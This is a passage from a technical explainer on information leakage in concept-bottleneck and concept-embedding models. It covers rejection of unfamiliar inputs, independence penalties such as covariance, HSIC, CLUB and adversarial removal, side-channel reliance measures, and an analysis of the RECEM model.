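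### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

GlanceNets have a second defence against leakage, which operates only after training. The model checks each new image in two ways and refuses to classify it unless both succeed:

- The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² must be below a threshold, where x̂ is the rebuilt image.
- The code must lie within a set distance of at least one class prototype.

Marconato and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of the training images pass. In a model trained only on 4s and 5s, a 3 might fail because its code is far from both prototypes, and an 8 might fail because the decoder reconstructs it poorly.

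To test this, they repeated the 2021 odd-or-even digit experiment with concepts trained only on 4s and 5s. The GlanceNet had ten latent numbers, two for the concepts and eight for opaque factors. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. They replaced the prediction for every rejected image with a random guess.

A further test used dSprites. During training, the shapes varied in form, size and rotation but stayed near the centre of the image. The later task was deciding which of two opposite corners a shape was closer to, although the model had no concept for position. Every latent number was a concept, so there were no opaque factors.

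| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet with rejection | about 2% | almost none |

On the digits, the version without rejection leaked as much as a CBM, even though it had eight opaque factors and a decoder. On dSprites it leaked more than the CBM. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment and disentanglement are not enough to prevent leakage, and that rejection is critical. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also credits the rejection of unfamiliar samples for reducing leakage in GlanceNets.

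Leakage is low with rejection largely because the test scores each rejected image as a random guess, which adds no leakage. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits. If the remaining 15% leaked at the original rate of 30%, total leakage would fall to 4.5%. On dSprites the model rejected almost every image, mainly because it could not reconstruct shapes away from the centre.

### Why rejection does not replace separation

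Rejection leaves the concept codes unchanged. The "is a 4" score for an image of an 8 still contains information about the 8, but the model does not use it. Separation would change the code so that the model could classify the image without using the irrelevant information.

The difference matters most for familiar images. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues discussed a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Cats and dogs have both, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The test images resemble the training images, so a check for unfamiliar inputs should accept them. They attribute this kind of leakage to a failure to separate content from style, which only a better representation can fix. The same problem arises with an image of a gull over water if the model was trained on such images.

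Separation may not be possible for unfamiliar images. The shapes never moved in the dSprites model's training images, so training could not teach the model to keep position out of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that disentanglement methods generally fail on inputs outside their training range, and they recommend rejecting such inputs even when a model separates the factors well on familiar ones. More annotation doesn't help either. In the digit test, whether an image shows a 4 or a 5 is statistically related to whether it shows some other digit, so a more accurate concept score can reveal more about the other digits.

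Rejection also has drawbacks. Two thresholds that each pass 95% of the training images can together reject up to 10% of familiar images. Rejection handles changes of background poorly too. A user who photographs a gull in a car park wants the model to recognise its white wing. A model that rejects the photograph because of the car park avoids an error but is no more useful to that user.

### Later versions of the split code

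Several later systems keep the basic structure but change what the decoder rebuilds. *Concept-SAE* (Ding et al., 2025) rebuilds the internal features of an existing vision model instead of its input pixels. One autoencoder represents each named concept by a score for whether it is present and a map of where it is. A second, "free" autoencoder captures the information in the features that the named concepts miss.

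*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) inserts a similar autoencoder into a trained image generator. Its code consists of named concepts and an unsupervised embedding for the remaining information. The reconstruction loss applies to both the generator's internal features and the finished image, to preserve image quality when the concepts are added. Training also includes random interventions on single concepts, which encourage the decoder to use the concept part of the code. Reconstruction alone does not encourage this.

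*ConceptVAE* (2025) splits ultrasound images of the heart into concepts and styles, and discovers the concepts without people naming them. For each position in a coarse grid over the image, the encoder picks one entry from a learned table of concept embeddings, and a separate block computes the style. The decoder learns to rebuild the image both from the concepts alone and from concepts and styles together. Choosing from a table also limits how much information the concept code can hold. With 64 entries, for example, the choice at each position carries at most 6 bits.

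*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also adds a second code, but for the opposite purpose. This residual code captures task-relevant information that the concepts miss, and the classifier uses it together with the concepts. The two codes are dependent by design, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual. A user who corrects "white wing" therefore has to rely on the learned correlation between the codes to adjust the residual.

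## Penalties that keep the two codes independent

The more the concept code and the nuisance code reveal about each other across a batch of photographs, the more a dependence penalty adds to the loss. Penalties differ in the kinds of dependence they detect. As the two-bit example showed, none of them can determine which code the background goes into.

### Covariance and orthogonality

The cheapest penalty looks for linear relationships. For a batch of b photographs, put the concept codes into a matrix C with one row per photograph, and the nuisance codes into a matrix N in the same way. After subtracting each column's mean, the cross-covariance matrix is

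Cov = CᵀN / b

Entry (i, j) of the matrix is positive if nuisance number j tends to be high when concept number i is high, negative if it tends to be low, and zero if there is no linear trend. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) tests a penalty of this kind. Its printed formula leaves out the entries with i = j, but the sum should include them, because the first concept number and the first nuisance number can depend on each other as much as any other pair. Leaving them out would make sense within a single code, where those entries are variances.

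Orthogonality losses instead penalise two vectors for departing from a right angle. Concept bottleneck generative models, a 2024 design for image generators, use one to push the embeddings of named concepts towards right angles with the embedding for everything else. But two vectors can be at right angles for every image and still contain the same information. If the concept code is (a, 0) and the nuisance code is (0, a), their cosine is always zero, yet each can be computed exactly from the other.

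*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) applies orthogonality to the feature vectors of pairs of photographs, with no nuisance code. The loss pulls two vectors together if the photographs agree on a concept and pushes them towards a right angle if they disagree. If two birds share a wing colour but have different bills, the loss pulls their vectors together for the first concept and pushes them apart for the second. Adding the loss raised accuracy on CUB from 83.6% to 84.1%, but higher accuracy is not evidence that the concepts contain less irrelevant information.

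Covariance has a blind spot that a small example makes clear. Suppose a nuisance number U takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and V = U² is the concept "black wing", so that the wing is black whenever U is −1 or 1. Then

Cov(U, V) = E[U³] − E[U] E[U²] = 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0

The penalty is zero, yet anyone who knows U knows whether the wing is black. The two share all the uncertainty in V, which is

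−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ ≈ 0.92 bits

A linear penalty compares only averages. Here the average of U is zero for both wing colours, and the difference is in the spread.

### Whitening

Whitening removes linear relationships by transforming the codes directly, with no extra term in the loss. If X contains the concept and nuisance codes side by side, the whitened codes are

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

where μ is the mean, and D and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The formula centres the data, rotates it onto its principal axes, divides by the standard deviation along each axis, and rotates it back. Afterwards every number has variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0.

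Zabounidis and colleagues use iterative normalisation, which approaches this result in small steps. Stopping early, for instance after two steps, gives partial decorrelation. Running more steps can make training less stable.

Whitening the joined codes also decorrelates the concepts from one another, which is a disadvantage when concepts really do go together, such as black heads and black backs. Like the covariance penalty, whitening also misses nonlinear dependence. U and V in the example are already uncorrelated, so whitening would only shift and rescale them, and V could still be determined from U.

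### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to non-linear relationships. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two codes are, such as a bell curve that is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two codes are dependent, photographs with similar concept codes will also tend to have similar nuisance codes. With a kernel k for the concept codes c and a kernel h for the nuisance codes n, the estimate from a batch of b photographs is

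HSIC = (1/b²) Σᵢⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) h(nᵢ, nⱼ) + (1/b⁴) Σᵢⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) Σₗₘ h(nₗ, nₘ) − (2/b³) Σᵢⱼₗ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) h(nᵢ, nₗ)

If the codes are independent and the batch is large, all three averages are close to the mean concept similarity times the mean nuisance similarity. The terms then cancel, because their coefficients are 1, 1 and −2. Jaiswal and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term, which must be a misprint, since it would give independent codes a large penalty.

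HSIC does register the dependence between U and V. Take the simplest kernel, which is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. Two random photographs have the same U one time in three, and whenever they do, they also have the same V, so the first average is 1/3. They have the same V with probability 5/9, which makes each of the other two averages 1/3 × 5/9 = 5/27. The result is

HSIC = 9/27 + 5/27 − 10/27 = 4/27

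With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the codes are independent, but how well it detects dependence in practice depends on the kernel's width. A very wide bell curve is almost flat over the range of the codes, so HSIC behaves like the covariance penalty and misses the same relationships. If the curve is very narrow, each photograph is similar only to itself, and the estimate is about 1/b whatever the codes contain. The right width depends on the scale of the codes, which changes during training.

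Jaiswal and colleagues compared HSIC with limiting the information in both codes, which is another way to make them independent. They trained models on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, then tested them on digits rotated further.

| Method | Digits recognised at ±55° | Digits recognised at ±65° |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the predictive code only | 86.5% | 70.7% |
| Limit on both codes | 86.9% | 72.4% |
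| Limit on the predictive code, plus HSIC | 87.3% | 73.2% |

HSIC did best, by a small margin. Cai and colleagues combine HSIC with an adversary in RECEM, their concept embedding model with a nuisance code.

### An upper bound on mutual information

Mutual information registers every kind of dependence, but it is hard to compute for long vectors. The contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB), from *CLUB* (2020), replaces it with a quantity that is easier to estimate:

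I_CLUB = E_matched[log p(n | c)] − E_mismatched[log p(n | c)]

The first average is over matched pairs, in which both codes come from the same photograph. The second is over mismatched pairs, such as the concept code of a crow with the nuisance code of a gull. If the codes are independent, the two averages are equal and the result is zero. Otherwise the result is at least as large as the mutual information, so reducing it to zero would guarantee independence.

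This guarantee requires the true conditional distribution p(n | c), which is unknown for a neural network's codes. In practice, a second network q learns to predict the nuisance code from the concept code. The penalty uses q in place of p, so its quality depends on how closely q approximates p.

The CLUB penalty can greatly overestimate the shared information or miss it entirely, depending on q. In the example, the codes share 0.92 bits. If q is the true distribution, CLUB is infinite, because mismatched pairs such as U = 0 with a black wing have probability zero. If q is a bell curve of fixed width whose centre depends on V, the penalty is zero, because U averages zero for both wing colours and so the best such q makes the same prediction for both. A bell curve whose width also depends on V can distinguish the two colours.

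### An adversary with reversed gradients

Another approach trains an adversary, a network that tries to predict the unwanted information from a code, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the usual implementation. A gradient reversal layer g sits between the encoder h and the adversary a. It passes the code forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradients by −λ on the way back. The whole system can then minimise a single loss:

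L_task(f(h(x)), y) + L_adversary(a(g(h(x))), z)

Here f is the task classifier, y is the task label, and z is the label of the unwanted information. The encoder receives the adversary's gradients with their sign reversed, so its updates change the code to make the adversary's prediction worse.

The adversary can pick up non-linear relationships. In the example, a linear adversary could not predict the wing colour from U, but a network with one hidden layer could learn to predict it from whether U is far from zero.

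An adversary needs labels for whatever it removes. CUB has concept labels, so an adversary can help remove concepts from the nuisance code. But CUB has no labels for branches or sea, so the adversary cannot remove those from the concept embeddings unless somebody annotates them.

An adversary's failure is also weak evidence that the information has gone. Its average cross-entropy loss cannot fall below the uncertainty about z that remains once the code is known, and a poor adversary has a higher loss than that. Therefore

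I(code; z) ≥ H(z) − L_adversary

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z without the code. Unlike CLUB with the true distribution, this is a lower bound on the shared information. The encoder can push it to zero by exploiting the adversary's weaknesses, without removing the information.

### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg showed that this happens. They trained text encoders to predict either whether a Twitter message was positive or negative, using its emojis as the label, or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the encoder's output. The race labels were estimated from the language and location of the tweets. Every label had two equally common values, so guessing scored 50%.

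During training for sentiment, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about chance, which suggested that the encoder no longer represented race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but it scored 56.0% when the adversary scored 49.0%. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in all four settings.

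| Task | Attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary did remove some information, mostly about race. A likely reason for the gap is that the adversary has to learn from a code that keeps changing, while the attacker learns from a fixed one. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because attackers trained on most of the encoder's training data still scored between 58% and 64% on the rest of it.

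Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Five adversaries working together reduced the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Raising λ to 5 also left sentiment accuracy at chance. In a harder version with race and sentiment correlated in the training data, a larger adversary increased leakage from about 61% to between 64% and 69%.

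Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) complicate the result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a follow-up co-written by Elazar. They tested whether the gender and age attackers worked on other text. The attackers scored about 54% and 53% on held-out authors from the original collection. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts, most scores were within two percentage points of chance. The clearest exception was age in blogs, at 55%.

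Attackers trained on the encoder without an adversary generalised just as poorly. Their accuracy on age fell from 68% in the original collection to about 51% or less elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned accidental patterns in one sample of tweets, and that these patterns would not bias decisions about new tweets. They did not retest race, although the best-known numbers in the original study are for race. Elazar and Goldberg had already tried 166,000 new tweets from the same corpus in that study, and the attacker's accuracy on race rose to 59.7%.

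The two studies support a stricter test for concept models than relying on the adversary's own score. After training, researchers would freeze the encoder, train a new classifier to predict the unwanted information, and test that classifier on photographs from another source.

Later work has tried to improve the adversary itself. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) presents a design that, under certain conditions, provably converges without leaking the protected attribute. Its experiments on eight datasets measure how many bits it takes to communicate the attribute labels to someone who has the representations. This took significantly more bits than with ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that the attribute became harder to extract but not that it was absent.

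### Testing the penalties on a side channel

Zabounidis and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of penalties in concept models. They studied models with a side channel, a second code that the classifier uses along with the concepts. They call this code a residual. The danger is that the residual duplicates the concepts, which lets the classifier predict without using them.

They trained the classifier on the true concepts and let the label loss update the residual but not the concept predictions. This kept label information from leaking into the concepts, so the experiment isolates leakage into the residual. They compared models with no penalty, the covariance penalty, whitening and CLUB on four tasks:

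- CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of everyday images in 20 groups of five. The groups are the concepts, so perfect concepts alone would allow only 20% accuracy.
- CUB with majority voting has concepts that nearly determine the species.
- CUB without majority voting uses the noisy original annotations.
- The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) dataset consists of knee X-rays. The task is to grade arthritis on a four-level scale from ten clinical concepts.

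Each model went through three tests. The *true concepts* test replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones. If the concepts determine the class, accuracy should rise to the level of a pure bottleneck, which has no residual. The *random concepts* test gives the classifier the concept predictions for another image. Accuracy should collapse if the model relies on its concepts. The *random residuals* test keeps the concepts but replaces the residual with an arbitrary one. A model with a complete concept list should lose little accuracy, while one with an incomplete list should lose whatever accuracy the residual legitimately added.

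The table gives average accuracy over three runs. In the "normal" column, the model uses its own concepts and residual.

| Dataset | Penalty | Normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Pure bottleneck | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| | None | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| | Covariance | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| | Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
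| | CLUB | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CUB, noisy concepts | Pure bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.02 | – |
| | None | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| | Covariance | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| | Whitening | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| | CLUB | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| CUB, majority vote | Pure bottleneck | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| | None | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| | Covariance | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
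| | Whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| | CLUB | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| OAI | Pure bottleneck | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.39 | – |
| | None | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| | Covariance | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| | Whitening | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| | CLUB | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The CUB results with majority voting show that the usual intervention test can overstate how much a model relies on its concepts. Without a penalty, correcting the concepts raises accuracy from 0.79 to 0.93, but replacing them with those of a random other bird lowers it only to 0.75, compared with 0.02 for a pure bottleneck. The residual alone is almost enough to identify the species. Whitening and CLUB both reach 0.96 with true concepts, but with random ones whitening still scores 0.60 and CLUB 0.19.

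On CIFAR-100, neither linear method reduced reliance on the residual. CLUB raised accuracy with true concepts from 0.72 to 0.83 and cut accuracy with random concepts from 0.59 to 0.08. An ideal residual would encode only which of the five classes in the group is correct. Given a random group, a model with this residual would be right about one time in 20, so 0.08 is close to the best possible. With random residuals, CLUB's accuracy was 0.11, the same as the pure bottleneck's.

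When given the true concepts on CIFAR-100, models trained with no penalty or with the covariance penalty were most accurate with a residual of about two dimensions. Their accuracy fell as the residual grew beyond that. With the CLUB penalty, accuracy kept rising as the residual grew, so a large residual could add information without displacing the concepts.

The OAI results show why the third test is useful. With random concepts, whitening and CLUB both score almost the same as the pure bottleneck. With random residuals, whitening falls to 0.56, while CLUB stays at 0.66, almost its normal accuracy. So the whitened model still depends on its residual, even though it also needs the right concepts.

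With noisy concepts on CUB, CLUB lowers normal accuracy from 0.76 to 0.73. These concepts are poor enough that even the pure bottleneck does worse with the annotated values than with its own predictions. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the other models learn to ignore them, while the penalty forces the classifier to use them. Accuracy also falls from 0.79 to 0.76 on CUB with majority voting, and from 0.72 to 0.67 on OAI, which is below the pure bottleneck. Some of this loss is expected, because a residual that is kept from repeating the concepts can add little when the concepts nearly determine the class.

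Zabounidis and colleagues also checked whether measured dependence predicts how well a model responds to true concepts. On CIFAR-100, for residuals of 8 to 32 numbers, estimated mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between models, and cross-correlation for at most 13%. On CUB, cross-correlation was the better predictor for residuals of up to eight numbers. The mutual-information estimates came from CLUB, which one group of models was trained to minimise, and this may partly explain the strong correlations.

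The benchmark is good evidence that linear penalties are too weak for side channels. It does not compare CLUB with HSIC or an adversary, either of which might work as well. It also tests for concepts in the second code but not for background in the first. The random-residual test would have no effect on a split-code model like a GlanceNet, because its classifier never receives the second code.

### Limiting reliance on a side channel

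A penalty on dependence changes what the side channel contains. Two designs from 2025 limit how much the classifier relies on it instead.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a concept reasoning model (CREAM), in which a predefined graph specifies which concepts may influence which classes. The model has an optional side channel with one number per class. During training, it drops the entire side channel at random with probability p. The classifier then has to predict from the concepts alone, so it cannot learn to ignore them.

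To measure the result, they define concept channel importance (CCI):

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s)

where φ_c and φ_s are the contributions of the concepts and the side channel to the model's predictions. These are Shapley values, which average a channel's contribution over the orders in which one could add the channels. With two channels,

φ_c = ½ [v(c) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(c, s) − v(s)]

where v is the model's predictive performance with the channels in brackets. A CCI near 1 means that predictions rest almost entirely on the concepts.

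Kalampalikis and colleagues require a CCI above 0.5, which is a modest standard. If the side channel duplicated the concepts so fully that either channel alone performed as well as both together, the two would contribute equally and the CCI would be exactly 0.5.

Raising p increased the CCI, and models with a higher CCI gained more accuracy when users corrected their concepts. With almost no dropping, the CCI fell below the 0.5 threshold. In a clothing dataset with only eight broad concepts, a classifier given the true concepts reached 60% accuracy. CREAM scored 57.1% without its side channel and 92.4% with it, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network. The side channel still provided this advantage with p close to 1. It was most active for classes that the concepts cannot separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and nearly constant for classes that they determine, such as trousers. When the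 concept list was complete, a high p slightly reduced accuracy.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use a simpler measure. They run each model twice, once normally and once in "bottleneck mode", with the side channel replaced by a value that does not depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which both runs give the same prediction. They say that if a model scores 60% on 1,000 test images, its true score is between 58% and 62% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use, gives a wider range of about 56% to 64%.

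They also turn the comparison into a training loss that penalises differences between the normal and bottleneck predictions. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. The new loss raised the scores and gave better trade-offs between accuracy and independence than random dropping did. One model used a linear classifier to judge whether a celebrity looked young. With the new loss, its accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of its largest weights had been on unnamed side-channel numbers, but after the change the largest were on concepts such as grey hair.

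Debot and Marra argue that separating the side channel from the concepts does not guarantee this kind of interpretability, because a side channel that is independent of the concepts can still determine most predictions using unnamed information. They also argue that separation is unnecessary, since a classifier can make no use of a side channel even when it contains a lot of concept information.

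Separation can be harmful if the classifier is too simple for the task. In the earlier toy task, the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear classifier cannot compute this from the two concepts alone, but it can if the side channel supplies combinations such as "the first but not the second". A penalty on dependence would remove those combinations and lower accuracy, even though the concepts contain everything the task requires. Either a more expressive classifier or dropping the penalty would avoid this loss.

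Their framework also treats the concept embedding model (CEM) as a side-channel model, with the probabilities as its concepts and the two vectors per concept as its side channel. In bottleneck mode, learned constants replace those vectors. Because Debot and Marra also round each probability to 0 or 1, every embedding then has only two possible values, much as the label-only definition requires. In normal use, a CEM trained with this loss relies less on information about the sea or the branch in an embedding, but the loss does not require the network to remove that information.

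## A concept embedding model with a nuisance code: RECEM

The Reliability-Enhanced Concept Embedding Model (RECEM) adds a nuisance code to a CEM and trains it with a decoder, an adversary and an HSIC penalty. Cai and colleagues released it in February 2025. Their paper appears to have no later version and no independent replication, so every result comes from one team. But RECEM is the fullest attempt to use the split code with concept embeddings, and the paper includes enough ablations (versions with some part removed) to check which parts help.

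Cai and colleagues added the nuisance code to keep a CEM's embeddings from changing when the background changes. They also added a technique called Concept Mixup to fix what they call semantic inconsistency, where the embedding of a concept such as "black wing" differs from one black-winged bird to the next even when the background plays no part.

### What happens to one photograph

A pretrained image network, ResNet-34, turns the photograph of the crow on its branch into a feature vector h. RECEM then computes each concept's active embedding cₖ⁺, inactive embedding cₖ⁻ and probability pₖ from h in the same way as a CEM.

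During training, a second encoder E computes the nuisance code, z = E(h). E is a single linear layer, so each number in z is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a constant. The code is as long as all the concept embeddings combined, which is 1,792 numbers on CUB (112 concepts with 16 numbers each).

RECEM also builds a set of concept embeddings from the true labels. If "black wing" is labelled true for the crow, RECEM takes the active embedding for that concept, whatever probability the model predicted. If it is labelled false, RECEM takes the inactive one. This amounts to intervening on every concept at once. A decoder D, another single linear layer, takes these label-selected embeddings C̃ together with z and outputs a reconstruction of h rather than of the pixels.

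A new photograph has no concept labels, so at test time the classifier receives the usual CEM mixtures, and the nuisance encoder, decoder and adversary are not used.

### The training losses

RECEM keeps the two losses of a CEM and adds three:

L = L_label + α L_concept + 0.1 L_mixup + 0.05 L_separation + 1 × L_rec

The reconstruction loss is the average over photographs of

‖h − D(C̃, z)‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the original and rebuilt features (an L1 loss). The separation loss has two parts:

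L_separation = CE(A(reverse(z)), y) + β HSIC(z, C̃)

In the first part, an adversary A predicts the species y from the nuisance code, and CE is the cross-entropy of its prediction. The gradient reversal layer trains E to increase this cross-entropy. The second part, HSIC, penalises dependence between the nuisance code and the label-selected embeddings. Its weight β rises from 0 to at most 1 during training, so HSIC's weight in the total loss never exceeds 0.05.

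For α, Cai and colleagues kept the CEM defaults, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set to 5 on CUB and 1 on CelebA.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the adversary and the label classifier are the same network. It uses the same symbol for both, and the nuisance code has exactly the length of the classifier's input. If they are the same network, the classifier learns to predict the species from the nuisance code as well as from the concepts. A separate adversary is more usual, and the paper may have just reused the letter.

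### Concept Mixup

Concept Mixup blends each active embedding with the average active embedding for that concept. For a photograph in which concept k is present, the blended embedding is

β c̄ₖ⁺ + (1 − β) cₖ⁺

where c̄ₖ⁺ is the mean of cₖ⁺ over all the samples in which the concept is present. Concepts that are absent keep their ordinary mixture. The Mixup loss is the cross-entropy of the species prediction when the classifier receives these blended embeddings.

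This could remove background information. Suppose, for example, that each embedding has two numbers, the first for the wing and the second for the scene. A black-winged bird in a forest has the embedding (1, 1), and one over the sea has (1, −1). Their mean is (1, 0). With β = 0.5, the blended embeddings are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), so the scene number is halved and the wing number is unchanged. With β = 1, both embeddings become (1, 0), which contains no information about the scene.

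Averaging removes whatever varies between birds that share the concept. It would remove the shade of yellow from "yellow belly" along with the scene, so Mixup moves the embeddings towards the label-only definition of relevance. If every black-winged bird in the training set lived in a forest, the mean would still include information about the forest, because averaging keeps whatever does not vary.

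Cai and colleagues describe Mixup as drawing a concept's embeddings towards their shared mean. The loss does this only indirectly. It penalises a classifier that depends on differences between embeddings, because blending shrinks those differences, but it doesn't penalise an embedding's distance from the mean. Once the classifier depends less on the differences, storing them does less to reduce the loss. The ordinary label loss still rewards useful differences, and it has ten times the weight of the Mixup loss.

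Mixup also leaves most of the embeddings unchanged. Many CUB concepts are mutually exclusive, such as the different wing colours, so any one bird lacks most of the 112 concepts. The inactive embeddings, such as those for "red wing" or "blue wing", can still encode background features like a branch or the sea, and the classifier receives these embeddings too.

*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach, penalising the distance itself without a nuisance code. The model learns one fixed vector for "black wing" and one for "no black wing", and represents each photograph's embedding as a Gaussian distribution, as in a VAE. A KL penalty pulls this distribution towards a Gaussian centred on the fixed vector for the concept's current state. Because the target Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction, the penalty includes half the squared distance between the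 two centres, whether the concept is present or absent. On CelebA, V-CEM and an ordinary CEM both reached 64.5% accuracy.

When a user corrects a concept, V-CEM substitutes the fixed vector, which is the same for every photograph, while RECEM keeps the CEM procedure, in which background information can remain after the correction.

### When the background predicts the species

The adversary removes species information from the nuisance code, so training does not encourage RECEM to store a background that predicts species there. Analysis of the other losses suggests they make this problem worse, although nobody has reported this finding.

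Suppose that gulls in the training set nearly always appear over water, and that the feature vector h contains the water. Each loss then has a different effect:

- The label loss rewards water in the concept embeddings, because it helps to identify gulls.
- The adversary penalises water in the nuisance code, for the same reason.
- The reconstruction loss requires the water to be in at least one of the codes, as long as h contains it.
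- HSIC penalises water that is in both codes, but has no preference between them.

Storing the background in the concept embeddings is the only way to satisfy all four. In the two-bit example, reconstruction and independence did not determine which code should hold the background. Here the adversary does determine it, but the background ends up in the wrong code.

If the background is unrelated to the species, adversarial training does not push it out of z. The decoder can then use z to reconstruct the background, and the HSIC penalty then discourages a second copy in the concept embeddings. The method should therefore work best on backgrounds that would have done little harm to the species prediction, and worst on those that mislead the classifier when they change.

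The network's one other option is for the image network to drop the water from h. The decoder rebuilds h, not the photograph, so neither code would then have to hold the water. The label loss penalizes this whenever water helps to predict the species. Backgrounds that do not help are easier to drop, and dropping them would leave the nuisance code with little to store.

An adversary trained to predict concepts would have a different weakness, because water can also predict "webbed feet". Background labels, or pairs of photographs that show the same bird in different scenes, would provide a cleaner signal.

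### Whether reconstruction needs the nuisance code

The vector sizes raise another doubt about the design. In the CEM that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on CUB, h has only 16 numbers. Cai and colleagues say they followed the CEM architecture. If that includes the size of h, the decoder has to recover 16 numbers from two codes of 1,792 numbers each.

The concept embeddings alone are probably enough for this. Each one is computed from h by a single layer and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values but does not erase them. Together, the 112 embeddings provide far more measurements of h than are needed to recover its 16 numbers. A linear decoder cannot exactly undo the shrinking or the switching between active and inactive embeddings, but it can approximate h in many ways without using z.

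The nuisance code alone can also reconstruct the 16 numbers exactly, since one linear layer can copy them into a longer vector and another can copy them back. A low reconstruction loss is therefore compatible with a nuisance code that contains nothing, everything, or anything in between. How the information is divided depends almost entirely on the adversary and HSIC.

The encoder's simplicity limits what they can achieve. Each entry of z is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so z can separate the branch from the wing only if h already stores them in different directions. Because h has only sixteen numbers to support 112 concepts and 200 species, it may not store the branch in a separate direction. The nuisance code might have a clearer role with a longer h, a non-linear encoder or a decoder that rebuilds pixels.

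No loss in RECEM ties a particular part of z to a particular concept, although Cai and colleagues call this part of the model concept-level disentanglement. The adversary and HSIC act on z as a whole, so RECEM cannot mark the sea as relevant to "ocean" and irrelevant to "flippers".

### Accuracy on familiar photographs

Cai and colleagues compared RECEM with a CEM and four other concept models on CUB, CelebA and AwA2. They trained every model themselves, using ResNet-34 as the image network, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows the results for RECEM and the CEM, with confidence intervals.

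| Dataset | Measure | CEM | RECEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Class accuracy | 79.0% ± 0.5 | 79.8% ± 0.4 |
| CUB | Concept accuracy | 96.2% ± 0.2 | 96.6% ± 0.04 |
| CelebA | Class accuracy | 41.7% ± 1.4 | 50.1% ± 0.9 |
| CelebA | Concept accuracy | 87.2% ± 0.3 | 88.6% ± 0.3 |
| AwA2 | Class accuracy | 90.7% ± 0.3 | 91.4% ± 0.1 |
| AwA2 | Concept accuracy | 98.05% ± 0.04 | 97.85% ± 0.02 |

On CUB, the intervals for class accuracy overlap, so the 0.8-point gain may be partly due to chance. The gain on CelebA is much too large to be due to chance.

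The CelebA task is artificial. Its six concepts are facial attributes, and each of the 64 classes is one combination of them, so the concepts determine the class. If errors on the six concepts were independent, the CEM's concept accuracy would give all six correct in about 44% of photographs (0.872⁶) and RECEM's in about 48% (0.886⁶). Slightly better concept prediction could therefore explain around half of the 8.4-point gain, and the rest would have to come from better use of the embeddings by the classifier. Neither improvement would show that RECEM removed the scenery behind the faces.

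### New backgrounds

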